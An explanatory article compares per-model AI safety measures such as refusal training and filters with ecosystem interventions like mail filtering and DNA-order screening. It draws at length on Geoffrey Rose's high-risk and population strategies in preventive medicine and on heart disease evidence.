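# Making individual AI models safe versus changing the ecosystem they are deployed in

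## What are the two strategies, and where does the distinction come from?

Efforts to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two broad kinds. Per-model alignment aims to make one AI model behave as its developer intends, including by refusing harmful requests, through training and the safeguards the developer runs around the model. An ecosystem intervention is a change outside the model that affects how likely or how harmful AI failures and misuse are, whichever model is involved. It might target software an attacker could break into, mail systems that carry fraudulent messages, firms that sell synthetic DNA, or the rules for businesses that use a model.

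Specialists in preventive medicine have debated a similar choice since the 1980s. A health service can find and treat the people most likely to fall ill, or it can try to change something that raises the whole population's risk, such as the national diet or smoke in the air. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose set out the terms of this debate in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). He argued that the reasons some people in a population fall ill can differ from the reasons illness is more common in one population than another.

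### Models, safeguards and a phishing email

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often one that has learned from data, which takes inputs and generates outputs. The debate mostly concerns general-purpose models, where the same model can draft a contract, summarise a medical file or write computer code. A deployment is a model put to use in a particular setting, with its users, tools and permissions. One model can have thousands of deployments. It may answer questions on a public website, take notes in a clinic, and run as an agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) inside a company's email.

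Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it on examples and ratings of good and bad conduct. Alignment training happens mostly at this later stage. It is meant to prevent misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse is a different problem, in which a person uses the model to do harm, and a model that follows instructions more faithfully is more useful to that person. Developers therefore add safeguards such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Most developers now combine several safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth.

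Much of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model. But many developers publish their model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, which is called open-weight. The developer's filters and account monitoring don't cover these copies, because they run on the developer's own computers. A user with some skill can also train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't take the model back. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are three to twelve months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

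Phishing, in which a message tricks its reader into giving up a password or a payment, shows how the two strategies differ. Criminals use AI for scams and fraud. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call such harms well documented in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but add that there is still little systematic data on how common or severe they are. A developer who takes the per-model route trains the model to refuse requests for fake bank messages, adds a filter to catch what the training misses, and closes the accounts of people who keep asking. A mail provider who takes the ecosystem route improves its filtering so that fewer fraudulent messages reach inboxes.

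A refusal stops the message before it is written, but it covers only one model, so the attacker can use another or write the email by hand. The model also has to identify the request as fraudulent, which is hard when a thief and an accounts department could both use the same polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. The mail filter works whether a person or a model wrote the message. However, it does nothing against the same fraud by telephone, it will sometimes discard legitimate mail, and every provider has to install it.

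The two strategies can overlap. A law that requires all developers to run filters is an ecosystem intervention, since it applies whichever model a criminal picks, but it works through safeguards on each model. Some risks are also hard to reduce by working on a single model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, alongside malicious use and malfunction, and a model could add to these systemic risks while doing exactly what its users asked.

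Researchers have recently given the ecosystem more weight. The first edition of the Singapore agenda, in 2025, divided safety research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems after release. When more than a hundred participants from 13 countries revised it in May 2026, they added a fourth pillar, "societal resilience", which covers monitoring, preparation, hardening and response across society. This includes repairing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues attribute the addition to the growing number of incidents, which they think shows that prevention alone is not enough. The addition reflects expert judgement about what deserves research and doesn't establish how well any particular measure works.

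Some epidemiologists have begun to study AI as they would air pollution. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personal exposure, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom, from ambient exposure, such as an insurer's algorithm deciding the claim of someone who has never used a chatbot.

### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Rose used to give medical students a question that came from a colleague, Roy Acheson: "Why did this patient get this disease at this time?" It is a good question for a doctor. Rose thought it had taken over research as well, with bad results. A researcher who asks it compares sick people with healthy people from the same population and looks for what sets them apart. That method finds the causes of cases, the reasons why this individual fell ill and the neighbour did not. It can miss the causes of incidence,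 the reasons why the disease is common in this population and rare in another. (Incidence is the rate at which new cases arise.)

His best-known illustration compares two curves showing the distribution of systolic blood pressure, one for middle-aged men among Kenyan nomads and the other for middle-aged male civil servants in London. Blood pressure varies by about the same proportion within each group, and the causes of that variation might well be the same in both, mostly genes, with a smaller part for habits and surroundings. But the whole London curve lies further to the right, toward higher pressure. High blood pressure was common among the civil servants and absent among the nomads. A researcher could fully explain why some Londoners have higher pressure than others without knowing why Londoners as a group have higher pressure than the nomads.

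Rose's more extreme example was cholesterol. The curves for eastern Finland, where coronary heart disease was very common, and for Japan, where it was not, barely overlapped. Both countries had men with high cholesterol by local standards, but doctors in the two places would have disagreed about what "high" meant. Laboratories usually define a normal result by what is common locally, so a dangerous level counts as normal if nearly everybody in a country has it.

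A cause that everyone shares is the hardest to detect. Rose illustrated this by imagining that everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would find no difference in smoking. They would find inherited differences in susceptibility and conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. In one sense they would be right, since genes would determine which smokers fell ill. According to Rose, actual researchers were able to detect the effect of cigarettes because the populations they studied happened to contain roughly equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers.

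He also gave a real but less certain example. Within Scotland, where all the water is soft, towns with softer drinking water had no higher rate of death from heart disease than other towns. Across the whole United Kingdom, where hardness varies a great deal, the correlation between hardness and cardiovascular deaths was −0.67, so harder water went with fewer deaths. A study confined to Scotland could not have found this, however many patients it enrolled.

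Rose's reasoning relies on comparisons between towns or countries, which can mislead. The people who die in a place with soft water or a fatty diet need not be the ones who drank the most water or ate the most fat; something else about the place may be killing them. Epidemiologists use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of inferring individual risk from such group comparisons. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, grants that without a population that included both smokers and non-smokers, most researchers would accept such evidence about smoking only reluctantly. Rose himself described soft water as only a possible cause. Studies of migrants gave him some further support for the general pattern, because migrants tend to acquire the disease rates of the country they move to, even though their genes have not changed.

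Marmot gives two figures that show how much the two questions can differ, even when the data are good. In the first Whitehall study, which followed British civil servants, age, smoking and employment grade together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in death from lung cancer. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer, so whether a man smokes poorly predicts whether he will die of it. But 95% of the lung cancer deaths in the study were among smokers.

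### Cutting off the tail or moving the curve

Each kind of cause suggests its own kind of prevention. Marmot's example is a set of villages with dirty water. If researchers ask why some children in a village fall ill and others stay well, they may find that the healthy children's families boil their water, and they will advise everyone to boil it. If they ask why one village has more illness than the next, they may call in an engineer to build a clean water supply.

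The high-risk strategy is to find and treat the people most likely to fall ill. It aims to cut off the dangerous tail of the risk distribution and leave the rest unchanged. The population strategy is to lower everyone's risk by changing a shared exposure or condition, which shifts the whole distribution. Rose calculated from the Framingham heart study in Massachusetts that lowering the whole population's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure.

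Rose used figures on Down's syndrome to explain how a small shift for everybody can achieve more than a large one for the people at high risk. The condition becomes much more likely as the mother gets older. His table gave the risk at each age and the share of births to mothers of that age. Multiplying the two by 100,000 gives the expected number of cases at each age per 100,000 births.

| Mother's age | Births | Risk per 1,000 births | Expected cases |
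|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78,000 | 0.7 | 54.6 |
| 30–34 | 16,000 | 1.3 | 20.8 |
| 35–39 | 5,000 | 3.7 | 18.5 |
| 40–44 | 950 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| 45 and over | 50 | 34.6 | 1.7 |
| All ages | 100,000 | 1.1 | 108.0 |

(Rose printed an overall risk of 1.5 per 1,000, which his own rows do not reproduce. The share of cases at each age comes out close to the shares he printed, and the argument needs only those.)

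A mother of 45 or over has about fifty times the risk of a mother under 30, but there are very few such mothers. Women under 30 have about 55 of the 108 cases, and women of 40 and over have about 14. A perfect high-risk strategy that removed all risk for mothers of 40 and over would therefore prevent about 14 cases, while a measure that lowered every mother's risk by 20% would prevent about 22. The 20% is only illustrative. Rose used the table to show where the cases come from and did not propose such a measure.

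A proportional cut in everyone's risk prevents more cases than complete success in the high-risk group whenever the cut is larger than that group's share of all cases. Mothers aged 40 and over have 13% of the cases, so any cut above 13% prevents more. If doctors draw the line at 35 instead, the high-risk group has about 33 cases, or 30% of the total, and removing all of its risk prevents more than the 20% cut does. But if treatment can only halve that group's risk, it prevents about 16 cases, fewer than the 20% cut. The better strategy therefore depends on where the line is drawn and how much each measure can achieve. An Australian study of smoking, *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, likewise notes that treating a high-risk group can be more efficient when many of the cases arise in that group.

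The two strategies also compare quite differently per person than in total. The perfect high-risk strategy prevents one case for about every 70 mothers it treats, while the 20% cut prevents one for about every 4,600 mothers it reaches. The 20% cut therefore makes sense only if it places little burden on each mother.

Rose thought the Down's pattern was common, and later figures for other diseases often look similar. The World Health Organization's 2002 report used melanoma as an example, in a passage that the teaching site NextGenU reproduces. The 9% of people with three or more risk factors had 24% of the cases, so about three quarters of cases occurred outside the obvious target group. *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, a cohort study, found that a screening programme aimed at people at high risk would miss most of the people who later develop dementia.

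All of this depends on a condition that Rose spelled out some years later, which is that small risks add up only if they are real. Rose (1992), in *Epidemiology and environmental risks*, took the case of workers in Britain's nuclear industry. Policy set an upper limit of 500 millisieverts, a measure of radiation dose, on what any worker should receive in a lifetime. Few workers exceeded it, and they received only 8% of the total dose. If radiation harms people only above some threshold, the limit works. If the harm is proportional to the dose, with no safe level, then the other 92% of the dose produces about 92% of the cancers, nearly all of them among workers whose individual risk nobody would notice. Tall factory chimneys raise the same problem, because they spread the smoke thinly enough that no neighbour complains but don't reduce the amount of smoke.

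Often nobody can tell whether there is a threshold below which exposure is harmless. Studies of 40,000 radiation workers were consistent with anything from no effect at all to a safety limit fifteen times too lenient. Rose's 1992 editorial concluded from this that policymakers have to decide without knowing the shape of the dose-response curve at low doses, although the choice of strategy depends on it.

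### What each strategy is good for

Rose listed substantial advantages of the high-risk strategy. The treatment suits the person who gets it. A doctor can tell a man with high blood pressure to eat less salt and give him a reason that applies to him, and patients respond to that. In one trial Rose's team screened about 20,000 male civil servants, picked out roughly 1,500 smokers with further signs of danger, and counselled a random half of them to stop. He called the results excellent and explained that those men knew they had a special reason to quit. He admitted that it also helped that people are impressed by medical instruments they do not quite understand. Doctors, too, are more comfortable stepping in when a patient has a specific problem. The strategy directs scarce time and money to where the need is greatest, and if a treatment has side effects, the people who run that risk are those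 with the most to gain.

He weighed this against the cost and awkwardness of screening, which has to begin early and be repeated. The people who turn up are often those who need it least, and it uncovers many borderline cases for whom doctors have nothing to offer. He also called the approach palliative, because it leaves the causes of the disease in place and each generation produces new susceptible people. It also asks people to live differently from everyone around them, and a man who works among heavy drinkers will probably not drink less because a doctor warns him about his liver.

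The most damaging objection is that doctors are bad at predicting who will fall ill. In a British heart disease project, the men in the highest-risk group had both the usual risk factors and early signs of a poor blood supply to the heart. Within five years, 22% of them had a heart attack, more than five times the average, but nearly four in five did not. This group made up 2% of the men and had 12% of the heart attacks, so 88% of the attacks occurred in men outside it. Rose used to joke that, with his low risk factors, he would be very surprised to die suddenly of heart disease. He then found that heart disease was the most common cause of death even among men in the lowest risk group.

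Where the population strategy works, it addresses the underlying cause. The Down's syndrome table shows why its potential is large. It can also become self-sustaining, because once most people do not smoke, or food companies have changed their recipes, nobody has to keep persuading individuals one at a time.

Its main weakness is the prevention paradox, which Rose had already named in a 1981 article on cardiovascular disease. A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. In the Down's example, a 20% cut would lower a young mother's risk from 0.7 to 0.56 per 1,000, so her chance of benefiting is about one in 7,000, and she could reasonably ask why she should bother. Seat belts and immunisation also offer most people little individual benefit. Doctors find it discouraging as well. Many who took up anti-smoking advice with enthusiasm lost heart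 when only 5 or 10% of their patients stopped, and patients do not come back to thank them for preventing a heart attack.

Thompson (2016), in *Rose's Prevention Paradox*, doubts that this is a paradox in the philosopher's sense, because many small benefits can add up to a large one without contradiction. The difficulty is the moral question of whether a government should adopt a measure when the typical person cannot expect to gain from it. Thompson stresses that the burdens and benefits fall on the same people, and concludes that declining some of these measures can be justified.

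Even people who understand the arithmetic resist it. John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, recalls a prominent epidemiologist who had just given a talk in praise of Rose and then complained about a friend's fine for driving "just over 80" on the motorway. The epidemiologist asked why the friend had been picked on instead of the boy racers, a question the talk had already answered. John thinks this reaction is not simply irrational, because we have one moral reason to help those in the greatest danger and another to reduce the total amount of illness, and sometimes we cannot do both.

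The other serious weakness of the population strategy is safety. When each person gains very little, even a very small risk of side effects can outweigh the benefit. Rose cited a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that appears to have killed more people than it saved, though it caused fatal complications in only about one in 1,000 patients a year. Harms that small are hard to detect. Rose's 1992 editorial gives the example of fluoride in drinking water. There was no good evidence that it caused cancer, but if it did cause 50 extra stomach cancers a year across a whole country, no study could detect them.

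From this Rose drew a rule about the burden of proof. Some population measures remove an abnormal exposure, such as smoking or air pollution. These return people to something like their natural condition, so one may presume they are safe until there is evidence otherwise. Other measures, among which Rose included drugs, immunisation and jogging, leave the cause in place and add something meant to protect against it. People who propose these must produce adequate evidence that they are safe. The rule affects the choice between the strategies, because a drug that is worth its dangers for a few very sick patients may not be worth them for a whole population.

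Rose thought the two strategies were "not usually in competition" and expected many diseases to need both for a long time. But he called the high-risk strategy "an interim expedient" and thought the first concern should always be to discover and control the causes of incidence. By the time of his 1992 book, *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine*, he had concluded that those causes were mainly economic and social, and that the remedies had to be economic and social too. Marmot quotes this view with approval, though later trials and critics have complicated it. Rose offered no formula for dividing a budget between the strategies, and he thought protecting susceptible individuals would remain necessary as long as the underlying cause was unknown or could not be controlled.

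## What happened when medicine tried both strategies?

Deaths from coronary heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart muscle, have fallen greatly in most rich countries since about 1970. Over the same period, people there smoked less, their cholesterol fell, and their doctors got much better drugs. Researchers have therefore used heart disease more than any other illness to work out how much each of Rose's strategies achieved.

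### Sharing out the fall in heart deaths

*The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality* (Ahmadi and Lanphear, 2022) combined 22 studies covering about 500 million people. It attributed 48% of the fall in coronary deaths to the population strategy and 42% to finding and treating patients, which it calls the clinical strategy. About 9% remained unexplained. Ahmadi and Lanphear take this as support for Rose's argument for the population strategy.

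The gap is small, though, and the studies disagree widely. The population share ranged from 19% in Barbados to 73% in Iceland, and the clinical share from 25% to 56%. I², the share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 100%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular country. Ahmadi and Lanphear count 15 studies in which the population strategy had the larger share and seven in which treatment did, but their own table gives 14 and eight.

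All 22 studies also used the same computer model, called IMPACT. For anything measured on a scale, such as blood pressure, the model multiplies the number of coronary deaths in the first year by the fall in the population's average and by a coefficient from earlier research, which gives the change in mortality for each unit of the fall. For yes-or-no factors such as smoking it uses the population attributable risk (PAR), the share of deaths that would not have happened if nobody had the factor:

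PAR = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of people who smoke, and RR is how many times as likely a smoker is to die of the disease as a non-smoker. Suppose smokers have twice the risk and smoking falls from 40% to 25% of the population. The PAR then drops from 28.6% to 20%. The model counts the difference, about 860 of every 10,000 deaths in the first year, as deaths prevented by less smoking. To estimate the deaths prevented by a treatment, the model multiplies the number of patients by their usual death rate, the proportion who receive the treatment, and the benefit found in trials.

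So the causal effects go into the model as assumptions. Researchers can check whether the model's total is close to the actual fall, but if an earlier study exaggerated the effect of cholesterol, that exaggeration carries through to the result.

The model records how far smoking or cholesterol fell but not why, which is a bigger problem for choosing between the strategies. A man who quit because his doctor frightened him counts towards the population strategy, just like a man who quit because cigarettes became too expensive. The population share can also include the effects of drugs. *Decline in Coronary Mortality in Sweden between 1986 and 2002* estimates that lower risk factors prevented about 6,705 deaths among people without diagnosed heart disease, but 775 of those came from statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) and blood pressure treatment, which doctors prescribe one patient at a time.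 These problems can make the population share too high, but the models also left out lead and air pollution, which declined over the same period. Ahmadi and Lanphear think this omission makes the share too low.

The IMPACT studies give good reason to believe that lower exposure and better treatment both saved many lives, but we can't use them to estimate how many lives a deliberate programme of either kind would save.

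### Changing what a population eats and breathes

The best-known deliberate programme began in North Karelia, a province of eastern Finland where heart disease killed so many people that local representatives petitioned the government for help. The project started in 1972 and aimed to lower cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking across the whole community. After five years it expanded to the rest of the country. *The North Karelia Project* (Vartiainen, 2018) reports that coronary deaths in middle age fell by 84% between 1972 and 2014. Changes in risk factors explained about two thirds of the fall, and new treatments explained the rest.

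The 84% fall in coronary deaths is very large, but North Karelia was not a pure test of the population strategy, because the project also improved drug treatment for high blood pressure. The project's expansion also removed the obvious comparison group. Coronary deaths were falling in many rich countries, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

In the Norsjö programme in northern Sweden, doctors screened and counselled patients while grocery shops, schools and local officials worked on the food supply, including by making labels clearer. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* (Capewell and Graham, 2010) reports that the predicted risk of death from cardiovascular disease (disease of the heart and blood vessels) fell by 36% there and by 1% in a control community. These predictions are based on risk factors, so they are weaker evidence than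 counts of deaths.

Gains of this kind can also fade. *Associations among 25-year trends in diet, cholesterol and BMI from 140,000 observations* followed a similar programme in Västerbotten, also in northern Sweden. Cholesterol fell remarkably in the first phase, when work with the whole community was most intense, but rose markedly after 2007. A German programme that relied on advice from professionals and the media did worse. Capewell and Graham report that after seven years, high cholesterol had improved only in the upper social groups.

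Laws have depended less on persuasion. Trans fats, which form when manufacturers harden vegetable oil, raise the risk of heart disease. Beginning in 2004, Denmark required the oils and fats in processed foods to contain less than 2% trans fats. According to *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, the rule applied to ingredients instead of finished products, and consumption of industrial trans fats fell to practically zero. This didn't require anyone to read a label or see a doctor. The evidence that the law removed the exposure is strong, but estimates of the lives it saved need further assumptions about what would have happened without it.

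Capewell and Graham report that after Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2006, hospital admissions for heart attacks and related emergencies fell by 14% among smokers and 21% among people who had never smoked. People who have never smoked cannot benefit by quitting, so cleaner air is a plausible explanation for the drop in their admissions. However, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effect of other changes at the time.

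### Screening everybody

Health services following the high-risk strategy have usually started by inviting all adults of a certain age for a check that measures risk factors such as blood pressure and cholesterol. They then advise or treat those at high risk. Researchers have tested these checks in randomised trials, which are better evidence than the population strategy usually has, and the results are disappointing.

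*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of general health checks in adults* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 studies with more than 17 million participants. Thirteen randomised trials reported deaths from all causes, and ten of them found no significant reduction in the general population. None of the four randomised trials that counted heart attacks and strokes found fewer of them. But the checks did uncover more disease and put more people on preventive drugs, and most studies found modest improvements in blood pressure or cholesterol. Wang and colleagues rated 14 of the 22 randomised trials as having a high risk of bias.

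The table gives four sets of results. *Twenty years on from the introduction of the high risk strategy* (Feigin, Martins and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them, and a third comes from a Danish study, *Effect of population screening for type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular risk factors* (Simmons, Griffin and colleagues, 2017). The figures compare people who were offered screening with people who were not. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means fewer events among those offered screening.

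| Study | People | Heart disease | Stroke | Deaths from all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanMONICA, 30 years | 17,845 | 0.99 | 1.14 | No significant reduction |
| Inter99, 10 years | 59,616 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 15 pooled trials | 251,891 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Danish diabetes screening, 9.5 years | 1,912,392 | 0.99 (with stroke) | Counted with heart disease | 0.99 |

DanMONICA, a Danish trial, invited people to up to three health checks. The invited group had a 14% higher rate of stroke, a statistically significant difference (confidence interval 4% to 25%). This does not establish that health checks cause strokes, because Inter99, another Danish trial, found no such increase, the pooled trials found no clear one, and a trial that measures several outcomes can easily produce one bad result by chance. It is safer to conclude only that thirty years of follow-up showed no benefit.

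Health checks look far more beneficial in studies that only compare people who attend with people who don't. Wang and colleagues cite a Chinese cohort of 625,279 older adults in which regular attenders had a death rate 56% lower than others. Such comparisons can mislead because people who accept an invitation to a health check tend to be healthier already. In the Danish diabetes study, people who came for screening had a 25% lower risk of death than the unscreened population, but the invited group as a whole, including those who didn't attend, had practically the same risk.

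That study was large but not randomised. The researchers compared 153,107 people at 181 participating practices with everyone of the same age without known diabetes at other Danish practices. Patients at the participating practices were slightly better educated and slightly healthier, which should have made screening look better than it was. Only 18% of those invited attended. Screening found diabetes in 1,533 people, 1% of those invited, and Simmons and colleagues think this was probably too few to affect the death rate of the whole group. Treatment also fell short. Among people without diabetes who had high cardiovascular risk and abnormal blood fats, only 20% started a lipid-lowering drug and 53% of those reached their cholesterol targets within a year, so about one in ten did both.

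### Treating the people already known to be at risk

Treatment can still work. Feigin and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 51 randomised trials with 358,707 participants, in which blood pressure drugs reduced strokes, heart attacks and similar events by about the same proportion whatever the patient's starting pressure. They also report benefits from lipid-lowering drugs across a wide range of patients. In Denmark, people diagnosed with diabetes through screening also did better than those diagnosed in the usual way, although earlier detection can exaggerate the benefit in such comparisons.

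Feigin and colleagues conclude from the drug trials that doctors should stop reserving treatment for people above a threshold of predicted risk. But the benefit is proportional to a patient's risk, which is also a reason to start with those people. A drug that prevents a fifth of events prevents 60 per 1,000 patients whose risk is 30%, and six per 1,000 whose risk is 3%. Treating more widely prevents more events in total, but many more people take pills for each event prevented.

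Trials that targeted people at higher risk have had better results than checks for everybody. In one trial of preventive visits for 4,195 older people, which Wang and colleagues include in their review, 8% of the group offered visits died within two years, against 11% of those in usual care. After six years the figures were 19% and 22%. Wang and colleagues recommend concentrating health checks on older people and those at high risk. An early study that supports this found 40% lower mortality among men with very high blood pressure, but it is weaker evidence because it compared them with men from an earlier period, who may have differed in other ways.

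It is harder to establish whether treating a minority well improves the health of a whole population. Feigin and colleagues searched publications up to August 2023 and found no randomised trial of the high-risk strategy itself for preventing first heart attacks and strokes. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Population-wide impact of a pragmatic program to identify and manage individuals*, a trial in 120 villages in northern China. They trained doctors in 60 randomly chosen villages to find people at high risk and treat them, mainly for high blood pressure. The other 60 villages carried on as usual.

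The doctors found and managed 5,654 people, whose average systolic pressure fell from 155.0 to 135.2 millimetres of mercury. The researchers then measured a new random sample of about 40 older adults from each village, whether or not a doctor had treated them. The change in average pressure was no better in the intervention villages than in the others. It was an estimated 1.0 millimetre worse, with a confidence interval from 2.2 better to 4.3 worse.

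Chen and colleagues explain most of the gap with arithmetic. About a third of the older adults were at high risk, and fewer than half of those received regular care. Taking a third of a half reduces the effect from 19.8 millimetres to 3.3. Care also improved in the control villages, perhaps because the same county authorities ran both groups, and the researchers estimate that this halved the remaining effect to about 1.65 millimetres. The confidence interval includes an effect of that size.

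Doctors selected many patients because a reading was high, and a very high reading tends to be followed by a lower one even without treatment, so 19.8 is probably too generous. Even so, the trial should not be treated as a verdict against the high-risk strategy, because average blood pressure is a poor measure of what the strategy is meant to achieve. A fall concentrated among the people most likely to have a stroke should prevent more strokes than the same average fall spread evenly over everybody, but the trial did not have the money to count strokes.

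### Does better prediction rescue the high-risk strategy?

Rose compared the population strategy with a rather crude alternative, in which doctors treated everyone whose cholesterol exceeded a fixed level. *Revisiting Rose* (Manuel, Lim and colleagues, 2006) argued that medicine had since improved on this. Doctors could combine age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol into one estimate of a patient's risk, and they had statins, which worked better than the older drugs and did less harm. The paper used a Canadian health survey to estimate how many coronary deaths each of three strategies would prevent over ten years among Canadians aged 20 to 74.

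| Strategy | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Lower everyone's cholesterol by 2% | 5,160 |
| Give statins to all with cholesterol above 6.2 mmol/l | 15,500 |
| Give statins to all at high overall risk | 35,800 |

The last two strategies would treat similar shares of the population, 11.1% and 12.9%. The better result comes from treating different people, most of whom had cholesterol below the old threshold. Manuel and colleagues also challenged the premise that risk is widely spread. More than half of Canadians in the age range had less than a 0.1% chance of dying from coronary disease in ten years, and they accounted for only 0.5% of the deaths. Improving their health can therefore prevent very few deaths over that period.

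Capewell and Graham side with critics who objected to almost every input to the calculation. It included people who already had heart disease, who everyone agrees need treatment. It assumed that statins work as well in ordinary practice as in trials, and the headline figures assumed that every patient takes them. It also used a fall of only 2% in the population's cholesterol, when falls of 10 to 18% had occurred elsewhere. Manuel and colleagues had defended the low figure, calling a 10% reduction optimistic, and had shown that the high-risk strategy would match the effect of the 2% fall even if only 16% of patients took their statins.

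The result depends on the assumptions. Capewell and Graham put long-term adherence to preventive drugs at barely 50%, which would cut the number of deaths prevented by treatment from 35,800 to about 17,900. If the benefit grows in proportion to the fall in cholesterol, a 10% fall across the population would prevent about 25,800 deaths, more than the drugs would. The Swedish study recorded a fall of just over 10% in average cholesterol, from 6.15 to 5.51 mmol/l, though it took 16 years. Manuel and colleagues have the stronger argument about prediction, but their critics are right that a perfect treatment programme should not be compared with a modest change in diet. Manuel and colleagues declined to say which strategy was better.

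Capewell and Graham cite other modelling in which treating the quarter of British adults at highest risk would reduce cardiovascular deaths by about 17%, assuming normal adherence, while cutting cholesterol and smoking by 5% across the country would reduce them by 26%. Capewell led one of the IMPACT studies and has long argued for population measures, so he is not a neutral source for these estimates. The estimates also do not cover how a government would achieve the 5% cuts.

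### Who gets the benefit?

Population measures have also been criticised as unfair, and Frohlich and Potvin argued in 2008 that such measures can widen the health gap between rich and poor. *A conceptual framework for selecting appropriate populations for public health interventions* (Aagaard-Hansen, Hindhede and Maindal, 2023) summarises the reasoning. Poverty and poor education expose people to many risks at once, and a campaign against one risk leaves those conditions in place. Better-off people can also make better use of what the campaign offers. Alongside measures for everyone, Frohlich and Potvin wanted additional programmes for "vulnerable populations", groups whose social position makes them more likely to acquire risk factors.

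In 2010, McLaren and colleagues answered Frohlich and Potvin's worry by distinguishing "agentic" from "structural" measures, a distinction that Capewell and Graham adopt. Agentic measures work only if individuals change their own behaviour and keep it up, while structural measures change people's surroundings. A poster about healthy eating and a limit on trans fats both address the whole population, but only the poster requires people to have time, money and motivation. On this view, the worry applies much more to the poster than to the limit.

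The evidence mostly supports this answer. Hospital admissions fell uniformly across social groups after Scotland's smoking ban. The United States began adding folic acid to cereals in 1996, and the absolute difference in blood folate between social groups then shrank by 67%. Screening and treatment, by contrast, can lose poorer patients at every stage, from attending the first appointment to still taking tablets years later. Capewell and Graham found social gradients in statin use even in Britain and Denmark, where public health systems aim to treat everyone equally.

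Even so, a structural measure can narrow the absolute gap between rich and poor while leaving the relative gap unchanged. Suppose coronary disease kills 4 in 1,000 poor people a year and 2 in 1,000 rich people, and a law cuts both rates by a quarter. The rates become 3 and 1.5, so the difference falls from 2 to 1.5, but poor people still die at twice the rate of rich people. Laws also do not always reach everyone. Ontario restricted where people could smoke and how shops could sell tobacco, and smoking fell overall, but 34% of adults who had not finished secondary school still smoked, compared with 11% of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

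### Clofibrate and the safety of mass prevention

Rose used the World Health Organization's trial of clofibrate as his warning. The trial tested the drug on men who had high cholesterol but were otherwise well. The drug reduced heart attacks, but more of the men who took it died than of those who did not. Strictly, this was a test of treating people at high risk. It still matters for mass prevention because most of these men would have stayed well without the drug, as would most people who receive any preventive measure.

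Suppose a drug causes one death per 1,000 users a year, as Rose estimated for clofibrate, and prevents a fifth of coronary deaths. Among men who would otherwise suffer ten coronary deaths per 1,000 a year, it prevents two deaths and causes one, which is a net gain. Among men who would otherwise suffer two, it prevents 0.4 and still causes one. A health service that extended the drug to the second group would therefore do net harm there, even though it would prevent some coronary deaths.

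The early cholesterol trials recorded too few deaths from causes other than heart disease to show whether the drugs caused them, so chance may explain part of the clofibrate result. Later drugs have a much better record, but the calculation explains why Rose demanded more evidence for giving healthy people a drug than for removing an industrial fat from their food.

### The conditions for success

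Treating high-risk people prevented deaths where doctors could identify those people easily, had an effective drug and kept patients on it. Doctors could often identify them largely by age. Universal checks mostly failed to meet these conditions, and they are expensive. Feigin and colleagues put the cost of England's health check programme at £450 million a year in 2015, and cite an estimate that it prevents one additional cardiovascular death a year for every 4,762 people who attend. Economic models of health checks produce very different estimates. Wang and colleagues report a British estimate of £900 for each additional year of healthy life and an Australian one of more than A$133,000 for women.

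Population measures did best when a government or manufacturer could remove a well-understood hazard at its source and keep it out. Measures that depended on continued persuasion were more likely to fade or to miss poorer people. Removing a hazard at its source also requires political support, which can be harder to get than a prescription. Ebrahim favours the population approach in *What Is the Best Strategy for Reducing Deaths from Heart Disease?*, but warns that restrictions on tobacco and changes to processed food conflict with the interests of international corporations that have great influence over governments.

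The balance can also shift within one country. In England and Wales, the IMPACT studies attribute 53% of the fall in coronary deaths between 1981 and 2000 to changes in risk factors and 38% to treatment. For 2000 to 2007, the shares were 34% and 52%. The studies don't establish why the shares changed, but better drugs would increase the share due to treatment, and so would slower progress on smoking and diet.

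## How far does the comparison with disease prevention hold for AI?

Rose's two strategies both start from a population in which some individuals are at higher risk than others. In medicine those individuals are people, but for AI they could be either the models or the people who use them. The same safety measure can target high-risk individuals under one interpretation and the whole population under the other.

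### Is the individual a model or a user?

If the individuals in the comparison are models, most are harmless, and a few are capable enough to help with a serious attack or to do great damage on their own. A developer or regulator who finds those few and aligns them is following the high-risk strategy. The population strategy would change something that all models share or encounter, such as the software they could attack. It might also change what developers train them on, since the *International AI Safety Report* counts controls on training data among defences in the broader ecosystem. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, takes this reading unusually literally and treats the model as a patient with symptoms, a diagnosis and a course of treatment. Jeong has built a working tool for scanning a model's internals, but describes the treatment part as entirely theoretical.

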